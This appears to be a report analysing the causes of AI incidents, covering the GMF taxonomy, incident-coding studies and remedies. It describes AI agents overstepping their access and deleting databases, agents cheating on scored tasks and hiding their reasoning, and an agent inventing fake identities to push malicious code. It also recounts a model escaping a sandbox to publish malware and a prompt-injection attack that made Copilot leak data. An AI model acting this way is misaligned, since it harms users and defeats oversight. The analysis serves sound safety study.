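*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, the AI Incident Database's main attempt to add technical causes to its records. An annotator labels the system's goal (what it was for), its method (how it worked) and its failure (the technical fault that led to the harm). Each label is either "known", meaning almost certainly right, or "potential", meaning probably right.

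News reports nearly always reveal an AI system's goal but seldom the fault that made it fail, so the annotator uses the goal to infer the likely fault. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal was translation, so the annotator looked up other translation incidents, considered which methods such systems use, and drew on experts' knowledge of how those methods fail. The likely faults were limited training data and skewed training data.

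Inferring a fault from earlier incidents is reasonable when nobody outside the company has the logs, but it is partly circular. An annotator who sees one fault listed for several earlier translation incidents may list it for the next one too, and the fault will then look more common than it is.

An outage at Cruise shows how little the public evidence can establish. On 28 June 2022, about 60 of its driverless cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco after losing contact with a company server, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise Server Crash Causes Self-Driving Car Blockades On San Francisco Streets*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 253* combines this with other stoppages and uses the date of an earlier outage, 18 May. A test copy of the record on the AI Incident Database shows these labels:

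| Part | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Autonomous driving | Known |
| Method | Image segmentation (dividing a camera image into objects), geolocation data | Potential |
| Failure | Software bug, hardware failure, backup failure | Potential |

Only the goal is known, and a reader could infer it from the headline. Each of the three possible failures would need a different repair. The car probably uses image segmentation, but that probably had nothing to do with a lost connection. The labels also don't address why a car that loses its server should stop in the middle of a road, a design question that may matter more.

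Pittaras and McGregor's first batch of 41 incidents had an average of 3.78 technical causes each, and slightly under half of all the labels were "known". On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is now "generalization failure" (68 incidents), where a system did badly in conditions unlike those it had learned from, followed by "unsafe exposure or access" (47). But the ranking is weak evidence about AI agents, because the labelled incidents include 37 about autonomous driving and only 18 about chatbots.

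GMF also has no labels for management or human error, although its creators planned to add other perspectives. *From Incidents to Insights* argues that modeling the database on aviation encourages this emphasis on technical faults.

### What newspapers and engineers find

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents involving generative AI, selected from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two of the researchers coded each incident for every technical or human failure that contributed to it, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

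| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

Malicious use accounts for 40 per cent of the incidents, which fits the large share of scams and fake media in the databases. Li and colleagues acknowledge they often could not establish that a failure caused the harm. When it was unclear whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case they could imagine. The numbers are therefore a good guide to the kinds of failure the press describes, but not to what goes wrong inside a system.

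Engineers' records show very different causes of failure. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 incidents with documented root causes in systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies that contributed anonymously. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 kinds of failure, according to which connection between components failed first. Tools accounted for 29 incidents. Ten were timeout cascades, in which one slow service keeps a second waiting until the second fails too.

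The two studies barely overlap because one draws on news reports and the other on engineers' incident logs. Newspapers would not report a timeout cascade, and engineers are unlikely to log a deepfake scam. The study of incident logs also includes only failures with a documented root cause. This excludes any failures the engineers could not explain, which may be the ones most specific to AI.

Access to internal records seems to help coders agree on causes. Coders in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) could read the engineers' discussions, and their agreement score for root causes was 0.93. The score for failure modes was 0.67 in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, whose coders relied on public repositories.

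### Conditions the system was not built for

Developers have to make assumptions about where a system will be used. When those assumptions are wrong, the system may misinterpret its surroundings, or interpret them correctly but have no suitable response.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to Beene and Levin's *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (2019). The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

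Waymo's car in San Antonio similarly detected the floodwater and drove on. The sensors worked in both cases, so better sensors alone would not have helped much.

The evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause failures is strong for vehicles, because recall filings and accident reports draw on data from the cars. It is weaker for chatbots, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data and so can't tell whether a model got a question wrong because it was unfamiliar or for some other reason.

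### Fluent false output

A language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one, so readers can't spot the error from the wording alone. The invented court citations are the best evidence of this. Users' posts describe many similar failures by agents, such as CofounderGPT's invented data, but usually with weaker evidence.

False output causes harm only when someone relies on it. Li and colleagues therefore coded invented citations as both "hallucination" and "improper use", because the model produced the falsehood and the user failed to check it. They also found that hallucination was the failure that most often harmed users, whereas malicious use mostly harmed other people.

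### Changes with unforeseen effects

When a developer changes a model's training or instructions to improve one behaviour, the change can affect other behaviours too, and tests catch only the side effects that someone thought to test for. This happened with ChatGPT's flattering update and, in July 2025, with Grok's old instructions. Waymo's school bus release shows that driving software has the same problem.

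Developers' accounts and recall filings provide unusually good evidence that a change caused the failure. The behaviour began soon after the change, and in ChatGPT's case OpenAI restored the old version, which is close to an experiment. It is much harder to tell which part of a change was responsible, as OpenAI found.

Ezell and colleagues count training and built-in instructions as "system factors". These stay the same wherever people use the system, so they can cause a whole class of incidents, and a sudden fault in them is easy to notice.

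### More access than the task needs

The more access an agent has, the more damage its mistakes can do. An agent that misunderstands an instruction may only write a bad plan if its access is limited to reading files, but it may destroy a company's records if it can delete them. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the computer was unusable.

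Permissions appear as a cause of failure in developers' accounts, the AI Incident Database and users' posts. The evidence is strong because companies can look up their permission settings, and both Replit and Amazon acknowledged theirs.

Hindsight makes excessive permissions look like a more common cause than they are. Any agent that deletes a database must have had permission to delete it, so the useful test is whether the task required that permission. Replit's agent did not need to change live data during a code freeze, but Summer Yue's agent needed to be able to remove email because that was its job. Software that blocked each deletion until she approved it would have protected her better than an instruction the agent could lose.

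### Instructions hidden in what the system reads

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page or email as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore hide a command in the page or email, a technique called prompt injection. In one test that Ezell and colleagues describe, security researchers emailed hidden instructions that caused Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Attackers can also put commands in the description of a tool that an agent uses.

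Researchers have shown that the mechanism works, but incident records document it less than the other causes. The AI Incident Database counts a successful test on a product only as an "issue". The Morse code theft from a trading bot linked to Grok is one of the closest real cases. The rarity of such cases is weak evidence of safety, because victims may never find out that data was taken from their inboxes.

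### Pursuing a score by forbidden means

Developers train agents partly by rewarding success on tasks. If the scoring checks the result but not the method, an agent that cheats gets the same reward as one that does the work, and training makes cheating more likely. OpenAI has admitted that its training rewarded some of the behaviour that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

Punishing the visible signs of misbehaviour can make it harder to detect. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the reasoning and keep misbehaving.

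The best evidence comes from investigators and developers who could read agents' transcripts, as in METR's catalogue. It is strong for tests but weaker for everyday use, although the agent that took someone else's place on a gym class waiting list seems to have behaved similarly.

### People who were meant to check

When a system is usually right, the person checking it rarely finds anything wrong and pays less attention. Suppose a tool writes 10,000 citations, of which 500 are false, and an alert checker catches 90 per cent of those. A better tool makes only 50 errors, but the checker has grown bored and catches 30 per cent:

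500 × 0.1 = 50 errors get through

50 × 0.7 = 35 errors get through

With these invented numbers, a tool that is ten times better reduces the errors that get through by only 30 per cent.

Court rulings and accident investigations provide the best evidence, and firms sometimes admit the failure themselves, as Sullivan & Cromwell did. It is usually easy to establish that nobody did the check properly, but harder to establish why, since haste, boredom and bad training can look the same in a court file.

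### Deception or ordinary failure?

People disagree about whether the agent cases show AI systems failing in a new way. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that they do. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) cites incidents in summer 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute as evidence of deception, manipulation and loss of control. In the British institute's test, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

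Others see familiar failures of permissions and product design, as Amazon did with Kiro and Rick Claypool did with the agents in the Observatory's collection. IST's own analysis partly supports this view. IST finds that the same conditions enabled all the summer incidents: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. Security engineers would have objected to that combination well before language models existed. IST also finds that the agents were focused on completing their tasks and had no broader goal.

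One of Anthropic's three cases is hard to classify. Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but it did. It published a malicious software package, which ran on fifteen real systems. In its reasoning, the model recognised that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged. IST interprets this as a model pursuing its goal after noticing a problem. But the model's conclusion was consistent with its instructions, so an honest mistake is at least as plausible.

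The strongest evidence of a new cause of failure comes from comparing models. According to IST, OpenAI reported that earlier models had stopped when they reached the same obstacle in the sandbox. The weakness in the sandbox was an ordinary software flaw, but it did little harm until OpenAI tested models that could exploit it and tried to. An ordinary script with too much access might delete a database by accident, but it would not look for a way out of its sandbox or invent people to vouch for its code.

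So the ordinary explanation is probably enough for most of the deleted files and databases, but not for the Hugging Face break-in or the fake identities. We can call those identities deceptive without knowing what goes on inside the model, because their purpose was to mislead a real person. Showing a lasting intention to deceive would take much more evidence.

The practical consequence is that permissions and sandboxes still matter, but a company can no longer assume that a small flaw will go unused.

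### Human error or poor design?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the Uber operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The National Transportation Safety Board listed Uber's poor safety culture only as a contributing factor, though its findings about the company were severe. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Uber's software was designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. The company could review video of its operators but rarely did.

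Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with the NTSB that vigilance inevitably fades, in this case after 72 routine completions of the test route, but finds it inexplicable that the board still named the operator as the probable cause. He thinks terms like "automation complacency" locate the fault in a person's head when it lies elsewhere. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* differs from both, with a machine-applied label that lists AI as the main cause.

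All of these can pass a but-for test. Herzberg might have lived if the operator had been watching, if Uber had kept a second operator, or if the software had predicted her path. It is more useful to ask what would have happened with someone else in the operator's seat. If most people would eventually stop paying attention, replacing the operator fixes very little. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available again, which suggests that it reached the same conclusion.

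Green's argument has limits, however. Fading attention may be inevitable, but the operator could have avoided streaming a show while supervising a test car. Human error was a cause of the crash, but an investigation shouldn't stop there, because the design determined whether one person's error could kill someone.

Likewise, a judge is right to sanction a lawyer who cites an invented case, because checking the citation was the lawyer's duty. A law firm that wants to prevent this should also have software look up every case cited, since Sullivan & Cromwell's training and written policy were not enough.

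### Causes and remedies

The remedies below are those that developers and researchers commonly use or recommend. Few have published before-and-after figures to show how well they work.

| Cause | Main kinds of evidence | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions the system was not built for | Recall filings, accident investigations | Limit where it operates; add a safe fallback |
| Fluent false output | Court rulings, users' posts | Check automatically against a trusted source |
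| Change with unforeseen effects | Developers' accounts, recall filings | Test more widely; release gradually; be ready to reverse |
| Too much access | Developers' accounts, users' posts | Narrow permissions; enforce approval in software; keep backups |
| Hidden instructions | Researchers' tests, a few incidents | Train models to rank sources of instructions; separate untrusted text from private data |
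| Forbidden means | Agents' transcripts, outside investigations | Reward honest reports of failure; monitor agents |
| Unchecked output | Court rulings, accident investigations | Add an independent check; measure whether people do it |
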